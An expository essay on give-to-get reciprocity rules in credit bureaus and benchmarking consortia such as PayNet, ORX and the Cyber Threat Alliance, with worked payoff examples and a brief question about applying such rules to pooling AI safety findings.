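# Give-to-get rules in credit bureaus and benchmarking consortia, and their use for AI safety findings

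## What a give-to-get rule is and why data pools use one

A give-to-get rule makes a member's access to pooled data depend on what that member contributes. Lenders in the United Kingdom share consumer credit data under such a rule. When someone applies for a credit card, the bank wants to know what the applicant owes other lenders and whether they pay on time. Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect and sell nearly all of that information. According to the *Credit Information Market Study* (2026), a consultation paper from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, a bank that wants other lenders' full card records from one of these companies must generally give that company the full records of its own card customers, including those who pay on time. British lenders call this arrangement reciprocity. The *Information Sharing Principles of Reciprocity* (2018), from an industry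 committee, sets out its rules.

### Credit bureaus and benchmarking consortia

A credit bureau (in British usage, a credit reference agency) collects borrowers' repayment records from lenders and shares them among lenders. Lenders need these records because borrowers know more about their own finances than lenders do. A lender that cannot tell safe applicants from risky ones has to charge everyone for the average risk. Safe applicants then find the loan too expensive and drop out, leaving a riskier group. Economists call this adverse selection. Pooled records help lenders judge each applicant's risk. They also give borrowers more reason to repay, because a default that every lender can see harms the borrower more than a default known to only one lender.

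The records contain negative data, which cover serious arrears and defaults, and positive data, which cover accounts in good order, with details such as balances, credit limits and on-time payments. The World Bank's *General Principles for Credit Reporting* (2011) points out that negative data arise only when something goes wrong, so a borrower who has never missed a payment leaves almost no trace in a negative-only file. Positive data are therefore more informative, but a lender also has more reason to guard them, since a rival could use them to identify its good customers.

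Some bureaus are started by groups of lenders, while others are owned by outside firms that run them for profit. Members usually pay fees and in return get reports on individual applicants, credit scores (statistical estimates of how likely a person is to repay) and tools for monitoring existing customers. Central banks, by contrast, often run credit registries, which collect loan data from the institutions they supervise, mainly to monitor risk in the banking system. A supervisor that can order banks to report doesn't need to offer them anything in exchange for their data.

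Not every credit bureau requires reciprocity. The World Bank notes that some supply data to users who contribute none, and that a bureau with outside owners has a commercial reason to sell to as many users as it can.

A benchmarking consortium is a group of firms that pool confidential figures so that each can compare itself with the rest. Global Credit Data, an association of more than 50 banks, pools data on loans and defaults. Its members use the data to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, how much the borrower will owe at that point and what share of the debt the bank will lose. A single bank may have seen too few defaults among, for example, shipping companies to make these estimates from its own data. ORX, a non-profit association in Geneva, does similar work for operational losses, which are losses from causes such as fraud, human error and failed systems. More than 120 financial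 organisations take part.

In both cases the members own the association. Global Credit Data calls its terms of access the "give-to-get principle" and admits only institutions that can show they can deliver data compatible with everyone else's. Members get back detailed records as well as averages.

A lender uses a credit bureau to look up one named person, and a record without the name would be useless for that purpose. Names matter much less in a loss-data consortium, which banks use to learn about a class of events. ORX's founders set it up so that they could share loss data anonymously.

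### Why firms would rather receive than give

Data aren't used up when someone reads them, so shutting a firm out of a pool saves the pool almost nothing. It also does some harm, because an excluded lender will make bad loans it could have avoided and turn away people who would have repaid. There would be little case for excluding anybody if the pool didn't depend on firms to supply its data.

To contribute data, a lender has to extract its records, put them into the bureau's format, send them every month or so and deal with disputes about errors. The data it shares is also useful to its competitors. Lenders seem to worry about this, since the British rules forbid members to use shared data to target the customers of other specific members or to pick out new prospects. Large lenders have a further reason to hold back. They have data on more borrowers than small lenders do, and the FCA observes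 that pooling erodes this advantage.

The benefit of a contribution goes to everyone else. Each firm would like to use the whole pool without bearing a fair share of the burden of filling it, which is called free-riding. The FCA concludes that without rules or requirements, firms would share less credit information than is optimal.

A small table shows the problem and the effect of the rule. Suppose two lenders of equal size, A and B, are each deciding whether to contribute their records. Each lender gains 5 from having the other's records, and contributing its own costs it 2. These numbers are invented, but any would work as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

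| A's choice | B's choice | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | Contribute | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Contribute | Withhold | −2, 5 | −2, 0 |
| Withhold | Contribute | 5, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Withhold | Withhold | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the rule, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by withholding, whether or not B contributes. If B contributes, A gets 5 by withholding and 3 by contributing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by contributing. B faces the same payoffs, so both withhold and get 0, although each would get 3 if both contributed.

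The rule cuts the payoff for a lender that withholds from 5 to 0. If B contributes, A now gets 3 for contributing and 0 for withholding, so A contributes.

But the rule doesn't change the bottom row. If B withholds, A still does better to withhold too. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both contribute and one where neither does, so the dilemma has become a coordination problem. A give-to-get rule is therefore better at sustaining an existing pool than at starting a new one. This matters a great deal to the founders of a new pool but hardly at all to a lender joining an established bureau, because the other members already contribute and the lender only has to choose between 3 and 0.

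Something like the bad outcome occurs in practice. The World Bank describes data providers who begin to suspect that others are withholding information they consider strategic, and then decide to do the same. It says this happens more often where clear rules or incentives are missing.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that A and B are the same size. A firm joins when the other members' data are worth more to it than its own contribution costs, and whether they are depends partly on the firm's size. By the FCA's count, roughly 2,000 lenders hold regulated consumer credit agreements in the UK. Nearly 1,600 of them hold 1,000 agreements or fewer, while around 50 hold more than a million each and together account for over 85% of the total. A typical small lender's records are worth next to nothing to one of those 50, which mostly wants the records of the other large lenders.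 The threat of exclusion is therefore weakest against the firms whose data the pool needs most. If a dominant lender valued everyone else's data at 1 instead of 5, it would refuse to contribute at a cost of 2, with or without the rule.

The rule leaves gaps even in the mature British market. It applies to each bureau separately, so a lender has no obligation to report to a bureau it does not buy from. The FCA estimated from 2024 data that firms reporting to only one or two of the three large bureaus held about 17% of outstanding regulated agreements, and that firms reporting to none held a further 2%. The missing records can affect decisions, because lenders searched just one bureau for more than 90% of the credit applications in an earlier FCA analysis.

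The other weakness is accuracy. Checking records costs a lender money and mostly benefits others, so lenders have an incentive to free-ride on checking, just as they do on contributing. A rule that requires only that lenders contribute gives them little reason to do so carefully.

### Three forms of the rule

In the payoff table, a member either contributes or doesn't. A working pool has to define what a member must give, and how much, to count as a contributor. There are three basic ways to do this, and a pool can combine them.

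Under **level matching**, a member receives the same kind and depth of data that it supplies. The rule applies separately to each portfolio, or line of lending. A British lender that reports only the defaults on its credit cards can see only defaults when it makes decisions about cards. If it reports nothing about its cards, it gets no data for those decisions, even if it shares everything about its personal loans.

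A **completeness rule** requires a member to supply every record that meets a stated definition. Level matching alone would let a lender report full data on a thousand of its weaker customers, withhold data on the good ones that a rival might want, and still qualify for full data in return. The third of the British principles prevents this by combining both rules. Members receive the level of data that they contribute, and they "should contribute all such data available".

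The word "available" weakens this somewhat. The *Information Sharing Principles of Reciprocity* explains that a lender should share data where the customer has had appropriate notice and the lender considers the data accurate enough. The accuracy condition is sensible because it helps keep bad records out of the pool, but it leaves the judgement to a lender that may prefer not to share.

Under **counted contribution**, a member's access depends on how many items it supplies, or on a score of their value. For instance, a consortium might release ten outside records for every record a bank deposits, or give more credit for a rare kind of loss than for a common one.

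Credit bureaus rarely grant access in strict proportion to the volume of data a lender contributes. Level matching and completeness are the usual rules, and under them a lender that reports all of its 800 card accounts in full is entitled to the same depth of information about an applicant as a bank with eight million accounts. This suits the way bureaus work. They generally charge for their services, and a small lender with few applicants makes few searches, so use of the pool already varies with size. The value of a record also doesn't depend on who made the loan. If an applicant has an undisclosed debt of £10,000, the bank considering the application needs to know about it whether the creditor is a high-street bank or a tiny finance company.

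Completeness rules and counting rules differ most for a member with little or nothing to report. A lender that supplies only default data and reports no defaults in a given month satisfies a completeness rule, as long as it really had none. Under a strict counting rule, the same lender has contributed nothing and gets nothing in return, however carefully it lends.

### Origins

The British rules grew out of talks in the 1990s between lenders, trade associations and regulatory bodies about the use of consumer information in credit and marketing decisions. The participants decided they needed something more formal, so the industry set up the Steering Committee on Reciprocity to write and administer a set of principles. The committee could only recommend decisions to its members, but the bureaus required clients by contract to follow the principles, and a client that refused could lose access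 to the data. By May 2018 the principles were in their fortieth version and had expanded to cover business borrowers as well as consumers.

A new Credit Information Governance Body has taken shape in place of the committee, whose rule has fared better. On its *Credit reporting* page, the FCA says the committee was ineffective at driving change, representing a range of stakeholders, putting consumer outcomes first and acting transparently. In February 2026 the FCA expected the new body to adopt and review the principles, and it modelled its own proposal for compulsory reporting on reciprocity. Under that proposal, a lender that reports to none of the designated bureaus could carry on as before, but one that reports to any of them would have to report to all.

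The bank loss-data consortia came later and started smaller. ORX dates from the early 2000s, and Global Credit Data began in December 2004 as what it calls a loose affiliation of 11 large banks. At the time, regulators were drawing up and introducing the Basel II capital rules, which allowed large banks to base their capital on their own estimates of loss. Most banks didn't have enough loss records to make those estimates.

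AI developers also hold safety findings that their competitors could use. These findings are evidence of a dangerous capability, a failed safeguard, misbehaviour by a model or a serious incident. Could a give-to-get rule get developers to pool them? They are rare, hard to check and sometimes urgent, and a developer that reports none may have been careful, may not have looked or may be withholding what it found.

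## Whether competitors will join and how the pool starts

A lender that joins a credit bureau learns about people it has never dealt with, but it also tells its rivals about the customers it knows best. The payoff table above subtracts a fixed 2 for contributing. For a firm that shares with its competitors, much of that loss is business they may take from it, and its decision also depends on who else has joined.

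A finance company that has leased trucks to a reliable haulier for ten years knows that the haulier pays on time. Other lenders don't know this and have to charge for the average risk, so the finance company can keep the customer by charging slightly less than they do. If it pools the haulier's record, it loses that advantage.

Private knowledge also keeps outsiders out of a market. An established lender knows which applicants it turned down last year, but an outsider can't tell them from first-time applicants, so it ends up with more than its share of the rejects. In *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021) therefore predict that lenders will be slow to share where their rivals' ignorance protects their existing business, and quick to share where their own ignorance keeps them out of markets they want to enter.

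### When lenders gain from sharing

*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models a credit market in which lenders choose whether to share information about borrowers. Lenders in the model have more reason to share when borrowers move more often and differ more from one another, when the market is larger, and when information technology is better. Mobility matters because a lender knows little about applicants who have just moved from another lender's territory, so the other lender's files are more useful when more people move. Differences between borrowers matter because a record is useful only if it helps separate good risks from bad ones.

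Fear of competition from potential entrants makes lenders less willing to share information. But Pagano and Jappelli also thought that once some lenders share, the system tends to spread across the whole market, since each new member makes it more useful to the rest. They called the credit bureau "a natural monopoly" for this reason.

Padilla and Pagano (1997), in *Endogenous Communication among Lenders and Entrepreneurial Incentives*, found a reason for banks to share information about clients they already know. If only one bank knows that a client is a good borrower, it can raise the client's interest rate later because no rival will bid against it. The client foresees this and puts less effort into the business. If the bank commits to sharing what it knows, competition will hold the later rate down. The client then works harder, and the bank earns more on its loans now but less later.

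Suppose extra effort would cost a bakery 2 and earn it 5. These numbers are invented and combine present and future amounts. If the bank will take 4 of the 5, the bakery would lose 1 by making the effort, so it doesn't, and the bank gets nothing extra. If sharing limits the bank to 2, the bakery gains 1, so it makes the effort and the bank gets its 2. If competition left the bank with nothing, the bank would have no reason to share. The argument therefore works only if banks keep some of their initial advantage in knowledge.

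This benefit also depends on other firms joining. If no other firm has joined the pool, a bank that shares information gives its clients no reason to expect better offers.

### The tipping point

Let m be the share of the market already in the pool. A firm that joins gains 6m, because a larger pool covers more of the applicants it doesn't know. It also loses an advantage with its own customers, worth 3, and pays 1 in fees. A firm that stays out loses 4m, because members can now identify its good customers and bid for them. A firm therefore joins when 6m − 4 exceeds −4m, or when m exceeds 0.4. These figures are also invented.

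| Share of market already in (m) | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | Stay out |
| 0.2 | −2.8 | −0.8 | Stay out |
| 0.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Either |
| 0.5 | −1 | −2 | Join |
| 0.67 | 0 | −2.7 | Join |
| 1 | 2 | −4 | Join |

An empty pool stays empty, and a pool that gets past 40% of the market fills up. The first member pays 4 and receives nothing. (The flat charge of 3 is a simplification, since nobody can exploit a firm's records while the pool has no other members. But a firm that hands over its files has to reckon with whoever joins later.)

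In the row for 0.5, a firm joins because it would lose 2 by staying out, but it ends up with −1 and would have been better off if the pool had never existed. Members come out ahead of where they started only once m passes two-thirds, so founders who together hold half the market are still at a loss and have to believe that the others will follow.

Competition both discourages and encourages joining. It causes the lost advantage of 3, which makes firms reluctant to share. It also causes the 4m loss, without which a firm would wait until m passed two-thirds before joining.

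Firms differ in how much advantage they would lose by joining. With the other numbers unchanged, a firm's tipping point is its lost advantage plus its fee, divided by ten. Suppose lenders that would lose nothing hold 25% of the market, those that would lose 1 hold 20%, those that would lose 3 hold 35%, and those that would lose 9 hold the remaining 20%. Their tipping points are 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the market. If something brings the pool just past 10%, all the lenders in the first group join and take it to 25%. The second group then joins and takes it to 45%, and the third takes it to 80%. The last group stays out, although its records may be the ones the others most want.

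### How lenders joined PayNet

Liberti and colleagues studied a pool that formed in roughly this way. PayNet is a US credit bureau for equipment finance, the loans and leases that small businesses use to acquire equipment such as trucks, copiers and farm machinery. Before it opened in 2001, lenders regularly signed contracts without knowing whether the borrower had kept up payments on similar ones. PayNet's completeness rule required each member to share all its past, present and future credit files. PayNet collected these directly from the member's systems and audited them. Only members could buy reports.

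Each new member handed over its old contracts, so the researchers could see how it had lent before joining. They randomly sampled 20,000 borrowers and traced more than 400,000 of their contracts between 1998 and 2014. The contracts came from 218 lenders, including eight of the ten largest in the market.

The researchers gauged how much lenders knew about one another's borrowers by the switch rate, the share of a lender's borrowers in one period who no longer had a contract with it in the next. Few borrowers switch when other lenders can't judge them. Before the launch, 3% of borrowers in the median market switched each quarter, compared with around 6% in credit cards and retail banking.

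A market is one of 23 types of equipment in one of nine US regions. A lender's home switch rate was the average for the markets where it already lent, and its new-market switch rate was the average for the same types of equipment in regions it didn't yet serve. The main estimates fix both rates at their 2001 levels, before PayNet could affect them.

The measure is rough, since a business that pays off its last lease and borrows from nobody else counts as having switched. Liberti and colleagues got similar results from two other measures, market concentration and the proportion of borrowers with only one lender.

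Twenty-three of the 218 lenders joined in 2001 or 2002. Compared with later joiners, these early adopters typically had a higher switch rate in their home markets and a lower one in the markets they might enter. Their own customers were already leaving, so they had less to protect, and they had more to learn about customers elsewhere. They also typically had larger portfolios, spread over more regions and equipment types.

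The researchers then estimated a hazard model for all 218 lenders, which shows how the circumstances of firms that haven't yet joined speed up or delay their joining. The model used 1,694 yearly observations and controlled for anything that affected all lenders in a given year, such as a recession. A home switch rate one standard deviation higher brought joining forward by 29%, or about 1.5 years given an average wait of 5.2 years. A new-market switch rate one standard deviation higher delayed joining by about 1.6 years. Lenders that were expanding quickly without the bureau's help also waited longer. After joining, lenders entered 20% more new markets a year than before, and those markets had lower switch rates.

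The results on size qualify the earlier point that exclusion threatens large firms least, because larger lenders joined sooner. The lenders that held back had a large share of their home markets or specialised in a few types of equipment, so dominance seems to be a bigger obstacle to joining than size. A large lender spread thinly across the country deals with unfamiliar borrowers everywhere, and it tends to rely on statistical credit models, which improve with more data. A lender that dominates a local or specialised market already knows most of the borrowers in it.

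A World Bank comparison of countries, whose abstract Sokol posted on a competition policy site, is consistent with this. Credit bureaus were significantly less likely to emerge where a few banks held most of the market. They were also less likely to emerge where new banks could enter easily, which seems to conflict with the PayNet finding that lenders facing more competition in their home markets joined sooner. I think the two findings are compatible if the effect depends on whether the competition has already arrived.

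A lender whose customers stay only because other lenders can't judge their credit risk has much more to lose by joining a credit bureau than one that already loses customers every quarter.

**Lenders that stayed out lost customers.** As PayNet grew, borrowers switched lenders more often and concentration fell in the markets it covered. Once another lender had put a borrower's file into the bureau, the chance that the borrower would leave a non-member in a given quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points, nearly a quarter of the average rate. Liberti and colleagues estimate that when membership in a non-member's home markets doubled, its switch rate rose by half a percentage point and its market share fell by about an eighth. (The regression uses the natural logarithm of membership, so a strict doubling gives about 0.35 points and 8.5%.) Non-members' delinquency rates also rose, though that estimate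 is less certain. The rise suggests that their better borrowers were leaving.

These losses correspond to the 4m in the worked example. As the example predicts, lenders joined sooner when more of their home-market rivals were members, and this effect was stronger for lenders that were already losing borrowers.

The researchers compared borrowers in the three years before and after their files first appeared in the bureau. The control group was businesses in the same industry whose files hadn't appeared. On average, total credit rose by 3.2% and the number of lenders per borrower by 5.2%. But credit rose by 8.6% for borrowers who had never been more than 30 days late in the previous three years, and fell by 9.7% for the rest. The gains were larger where more lenders had joined.

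Members also learned about each other from PayNet reports, which showed the terms of a borrower's contracts but left out interest rates and lenders' names. In *Learning about Competitors*, Darmouni and Sutherland (2021) found that after a lender joined, the gap between the length of its contracts and the bureau average for similar contracts shrank by 7%. Lenders with large market shares reacted less. Copying rivals was associated with more delinquencies during the financial crisis.

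The PayNet study includes only lenders that eventually joined, because those that never joined never handed over their files. Every "non-member" in the study is a firm that later became a member. The estimates can therefore explain why some lenders joined sooner than others, but not why some never joined at all. Two of the ten largest lenders still hadn't joined at the end of 2014. The researchers found a similar distribution of sizes in their sample and an industry ranking of the 100 largest lenders, which suggests that the sample is representative in size, but they didn't test whether it is representative in willingness to share.

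Lenders also chose when to join, so some unmeasured change in a market could have both drawn lenders into PayNet and increased competition. The main timing results held when the researchers dropped the earliest joiners or the crisis years, although the new-market effect was only marginally significant in a simpler regression with one observation per lender. The results also come from a bureau that succeeded, and one that failed to attract its first twenty members would have left no such records to study.

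### Sharing in laboratory markets

An experimenter can vary competition directly, which nobody can do with real lenders. Brown and Zehnder (2010), in *The emergence of information sharing in credit markets*, ran an experimental credit market where lenders could share information that helped tell good borrowers from bad ones. Borrowers sometimes switched locations for reasons outside the lenders' control, so lenders met borrowers they didn't know, much as in Pagano and Jappelli's argument about mobility. A lender that shared information could lose market power to its competitors.

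Lenders shared significantly more often when they had less information about borrowers, and less often when competition was stronger. In the 2008 working paper, Brown and Zehnder judged the effect of competition to be secondary. The published version adds that where lenders may fail to coordinate on sharing, the lack of information about borrowers, rather than competition, drives their behaviour.

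Hoffmann, Kittel and Larsen (2020), in *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, found a larger role for competition in a different game. They divided 180 participants into 20 groups of three investors and six recipients, and each group played at least 24 rounds. In each round, an investor met a random recipient and could send them up to 10 tokens. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the recipient decided how much to return. In ten of the groups, investors could then tell the other investors what had happened, at a cost that varied from zero to one token (about 10 cents). In five of those ten, investors also competed for bonuses of €10 and €5 every eighth round.

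Investors shared in 44% of possible cases. Competition lowered the probability of sharing by about 20 percentage points. Small fees lowered it even more, and when sharing cost a full token, investors did it in only 9% of interactions. An investor was also 34 percentage points more likely to share if the others had shared in every previous round than if they never had.

Once the researchers accounted for the others' past sharing, the effect of competition shrank to about 7 points. Competition may have made investors only a little more reluctant to share at first, and most of the decline may have come from investors responding to each other's failure to share. Investors also cut off those who refused to share with them, a give-to-get practice that they adopted without anybody imposing a rule.

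Investors were also about 15 points more likely to share after a recipient had returned less than the investor sent, and about 10 points less likely after a generous return. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret this as a wish to punish. Lenders in credit markets are similarly less willing to share positive data than negative data.

The experiment had five groups in each condition and small stakes, so the exact percentages won't carry over to banks. The bonuses that increased rivalry also raised investors' incomes, though the researchers found no sign that income changed how much investors shared.

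### Why the first members gave

PayNet's first members had to share their files without knowing what they would get in return, and the bureau could have failed if too few others followed. They also had to invest in connecting their systems to it. They were willing partly because, by the estimates above, they had less private advantage to lose than other lenders and more to gain in new markets.

Some of them also gave their reasons in the trade press. In 2000, before the bureau opened, Wells Fargo said that PayNet would work as long as the contributing companies were significant, but that "somebody has to take a leap of faith". A large lender has more reason than a small one to join early. In the worked example, a firm with 2% of the market barely changes m by joining, while a firm with 15% takes the pool more than a third of the way to the tipping point, so its decision affects whether the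 others follow.

Other early members mentioned benefits inside their own business. Volvo's finance arm expected PayNet to streamline its process and save labour. De Lage Landen, one of the 15 largest equipment lenders, cited pressure to cut the cost of making loans and the advantage of models built on the data. In 2002, Citibank compared the bureau to cash machine networks, in which a bank had to open its machines to other banks' customers before its own customers could use those banks' machines. It expected lenders that joined to gain an edge over those that didn't, and almost all lenders to join as a result.

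These are public statements by firms backing a new service, so they may leave out less flattering motives. But the statements fit the estimates, and together they describe firms that expected the pool to grow and had uses for the data beyond winning customers from each other.

The banks that founded Global Credit Data had an easier start. Eleven of them began together, so no bank had to go first, and the Basel II rules gave each one a use for the data. The pooled records covered bad loans, so they were of little help to a rival looking for good customers to poach.

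## Setting what a member must give for what it receives

Once enough firms are willing to join, someone has to write rules for what each member must contribute to the pool. The rules define what counts as one item, how much of a member's business the duty covers, how far back the records go and how often members submit them. They also set out what a member sees in return and how it may use that information.

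### What counts as one item

British lenders report accounts, which are easy to define because each has a contract and a balance. Lenders seldom argue about whether an account exists. ORX's member banks report operational losses, which are harder to define. If one wrong price in a bank's system causes it to misprice a thousand trades, the bank could count that as one loss or a thousand.

Under *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011), the rulebook that ORX revised in July 2012, losses with the same underlying cause count as a single event, and members must report every event with a gross loss of €20,000 or more. If one pricing error costs a bank €50 on each of a thousand trades, the bank must report a €50,000 event. But it doesn't have to report a thousand unrelated slips that cost €50 each, even if its own books record them as one monthly total of €50,000.

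A low threshold brings in more events but makes members classify thousands of small ones. ORX also asks for more detail as losses grow. For an event of €10 million or more, a member must add the alleged causes, the jurisdiction, the type of claimant and its own role, among other things.

ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) have since replaced that text and classify events more finely, so the thresholds may have changed. Bank regulation still uses the €20,000 figure. In a disclosure template from the Bank for International Settlements, banks state whether they count losses starting at €20,000 or at €100,000 when they calculate capital.

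Organizations differ in how they treat records of the same thing from two members. When a company defaults on loans from two banks, Global Credit Data's *Frequently Asked Questions* treats the two records as separate because each bank had a different exposure and a different experience of the default. The Cyber Threat Alliance is a non-profit through which competing security companies exchange details of attacks. Its members share "observables", technical traces such as the address of a malicious website or a piece of harmful software. Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017) reported that an observable earned points only if it was new to the alliance. A second bank's recovery on the same borrower helps a bank estimate losses, but a security company needs a bad address only once to block it.

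### How much of the business the duty covers

ORX requires each member to report losses from all its banking activities, in every country where it operates. The British rule applies portfolio by portfolio, so members can join in stages more easily. ORX's rule makes it harder for a bank to leave out a badly run division, but it also requires a lot from a bank as soon as it joins.

ORX therefore allows exceptions. If a new member's records from some country or business fall short of the quality standard, it may leave them out as long as it has plans to fill the gap. Members needn't report the losses of subsidiaries they only partly own, and they may hold back some losses for legal reasons.

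Besides its losses, each ORX member reports its gross income every quarter, because with losses alone, partial reports would distort comparisons. Gross income is a rough measure of how much business a member does. It must cover the same activities and countries as the losses, so a bank that leaves out its US losses must also leave out its US income.

In an invented example, a bank has €10 billion of gross income and €30 million of losses, or 30 cents of loss per €100 of income. Half of the income and €20 million of the losses come from the US. If the bank left out only its US losses, its reported rate would fall to 10 cents. If it also left out its US income, the rate would be 20 cents, which is still too low because the US business has a higher loss rate than the rest of the bank. Matching the income to the losses therefore doesn't replace complete reporting.

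Income figures also make a bank with no losses useful to the others. Suppose three banks each have annual gross income of €2 billion. One reports 40 events, another 20 and the third none. Together they had 60 events on €6 billion of income, or 10 per billion. If ORX dropped the third bank for reporting no events, the rate would rise to 15, and every member that relied on that rate would overestimate its own risk. ORX sets no quota, so the third bank keeps its full access.

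Similarly, Global Credit Data's members deliver information on their entire portfolios so that it can calculate default rates, which depend on the borrowers who kept paying as well as on those who didn't.

A completeness rule only works if somebody could, in principle, draw up the full list. A bank's accounts record its losses, so "every loss of €20,000 or more" describes a definite set. Security companies have no comparable record. Much of what they know comes from customers' networks, and customers may not allow them to pass it on. Some members share only the traces they have seen at more than one customer. Jenkins (2022), in *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice*, a talk he gave as the Cyber Threat Alliance's chief analytic officer, said that no member shares everything it has and that the alliance doesn't expect it to. The alliance therefore uses points to define "enough".

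### How far back and how often

A new ORX member supplies its full loss history. Each quarter after that, it resends the full history along with any new events. For founding members, the history goes back to January 2002. Resending lets banks correct old records, for instance when a long lawsuit increases a loss. Collecting full histories also builds up a stock of rare events much faster than new reports alone could. ORX (2026) put the database at 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion.

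To provide a long history, a bank has to extract old losses from old systems and fit them to categories that didn't exist when the losses happened. Global Credit Data tries to adjust old records itself when a definition changes, but it often has to ask members to submit all their data again.

ORX's quarterly cycle is slow, though the delay hardly matters for a model of annual losses. Under the 2012 rules, members submitted data during a two-week window that opened at least six weeks after the quarter ended. That year's window for the first quarter ran from 21 May to 1 June, so banks submitted losses from early January more than four months later. ORX then checked the data before releasing them. ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* still takes submissions four times a year.

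Credit records go out of date faster, since a borrower can take out several loans in a month. British lenders usually report at least monthly, and JD Supra's *Credit information*, a summary of the UK's plans for compulsory reporting, gives the same minimum. Each member of the Cyber Threat Alliance holds its own copy of the shared database, which in 2017 updated every five minutes by default. At that speed, nobody can review each item before other firms act on it.

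When a member leaves ORX, ORX keeps the member's data and continues reporting them to the remaining members. Laycock explains that this prevents sudden changes in the statistics and stops anyone from identifying the departing bank's records by seeing which ones disappeared. The rule also makes the first submission a bigger commitment for a firm deciding whether to join, because the firm can't withdraw its data even if it later leaves.

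### Receiving before giving

British bureaus let a new lender use the pool before it has supplied anything. A new lender needs the shared data to decide whom to lend to, and it has no borrowers to report until it has lent. It signs a contract to share its own records and must deliver them within three months of first using the data, or, if it is launching a new product, within three months of opening the first account. If it never delivers, the other members have shared their data and received none in return.

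The steering committee was stricter with merchant acquirers, the firms that handle card payments for shops. In 1999 it had granted them access at whatever level the card issuer shared data. It later replaced this with a timetable for acquirers to share their own data. Acquirers that banks owned, or had owned, kept their access but had to supply positive data by 2016 at the latest or lose access to everyone else's. Independent acquirers got no data until they had supplied default data. The final deadline came 17 years after the concession, so an exemption may be much easier to grant than to withdraw.

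### What a contribution earns

The *Information Sharing Principles of Reciprocity* divide most lenders into full subscribers, which report every account in a portfolio, and default-only subscribers, which report only the accounts on which they consider the relationship with the borrower to have broken down. Each subscriber receives the same level of data that it supplies, except that a bank reporting only defaults also receives records of accounts at least three months in arrears.

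Matching can apply to a single field. Some banks prefer not to share the overdraft limits on their current accounts. Such a bank can't see the limits that other banks report, but it may use credit scores that take those limits into account. This compromise keeps the bank exchanging its other data. But the bank may lose little by withholding its limits, because a score may be all it needs for many applications.

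Banks that submit only resolved defaults to Global Credit Data receive only resolved defaults, while banks that also submit unresolved defaults receive both kinds. A default is resolved once the bank is satisfied that it knows the final outcome on all of the borrower's loans.

A bank that sees only resolved cases could easily underestimate what recent defaults will cost. Among shipping loans that defaulted last year, the ones already resolved are those that settled quickly, and quick settlements may well involve smaller losses. Unresolved cases are more trouble to report, because their figures keep changing until the case is resolved. Without the matching rule, many banks would probably wait until then to report them.

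Under level matching, members receive the same level of data they contribute, so nobody has to work out how many defaults are worth one set of on-time payments. But the rule only gives members a reason to share more if they want the higher level. A lender that is content to see only defaults can remain a default-only subscriber indefinitely and never share its records of good accounts.

Under a like-for-like rule, members may still receive less detail than they give. ORX's members report the country where each loss occurred but get back only the region, which makes it harder to recognise the bank that had the loss.

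### What members may do with the data

In Britain, the principles limit which shared data even a full subscriber may use for each type of decision. The table below gives a simplified version of these rules for a portfolio that the lender shares in full. A score here is a number that doesn't reveal any particular fact about the borrower.

| Decision | Positive data on individual accounts | Negative data on individual accounts | Scores built on positive data |
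|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing new people to approach | No | Only as a warning sign, to remove names from a list | No |
| Offering an existing customer another product | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing an application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managing an existing customer's credit | Only to deal with arrears | Yes | Yes |

When a customer applies for credit, the lender may look at all the shared data its level allows. But when the lender approaches people who aren't its customers, it may use shared data to exclude those who look risky, but not to pick out good prospects.

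Several other bans protect members from one another. A lender assessing an application may not use account-level data to offer the applicant a balance transfer from another member's card. A lender also may not remove the highest scorers from a mailing list because they probably won't reply, a practice known as topping. Card issuers exchange some extra data on how customers use their cards, but may not use it to pick out profitable customers or to discriminate against unprofitable ones.

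Whoever builds a shared risk score needs the consent of any member whose records make up 20% or more of the sample used for it, a protection that favours the largest lenders.

The bans on targeting should make lenders less afraid to join. If they cut the lost advantage in the earlier worked example from 3 to 1, the tipping point falls from 40% of the market to 20%. But the bans also protect lenders that stay out, because members may not use the pool to target those lenders' good customers either. If that also halved the cost of staying out, from 4m to 2m, the tipping point would be 25%. On these numbers the bans still help, but only if lenders believe their rivals will keep to them.

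The May 2018 version of the principles appears to be the latest. In its 2024 guide, *Principles of Reciprocity*, the credit unions' trade body ABCUL told credit unions that use the bureaus to comply with the principles.

Loss records without customers' names need fewer such limits. ORX's members use these records to calculate capital, decide what insurance to buy and judge how well their managers control risk.

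### Counting contributions

The Cyber Threat Alliance began in 2014 as an informal group of four security companies and became a formal organisation in February 2017. At the launch, The Hans India (2017) reported that members would have to contribute a minimum amount every day, and that the alliance planned to give them more access according to the value and volume of what they shared.

Michael Daniel, the alliance's first president, explained the scoring to Computerworld Australia later that year. A member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. A new observable was worth 5 points, and each piece of context, such as the group suspected of an attack or the industry targeted, was worth 10. A member could reach the minimum with 2,000 new observables and no context, or with 400 new observables with two pieces of context each.

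The plan for graded access seems not to have lasted. By 2022, Jenkins was describing a single threshold, above which members could see all the shared data. A single threshold is simple, and it keeps a small security company's customers from going unprotected because the company ranks low in the points table. But a member just over the threshold gains no further access by sharing more.

The Cyber Threat Alliance's minimum is now weekly. In SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar*, Daniel said the bylaws require each company to submit a certain amount of data a week, which the alliance grades. SOCRadar, a security company that joined as an affiliate member, also describes a weekly minimum. A weekly total suits firms whose discoveries come in bursts. The alliance gives no points figure on its home page, and Daniel expected the scoring to become more sophisticated,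 so the 2017 numbers are best read as an illustration.

Daniel wanted security companies to compete on the quality of their data and how they used it, rather than on quantity. The 2017 formula partly served this aim by awarding twice as many points for a piece of context as for a new observable. But as he described it, the points did not depend on whether an observable was accurate or whether anybody used it, so a trivial address earned the same 5 points as the clue that exposed a major attack.

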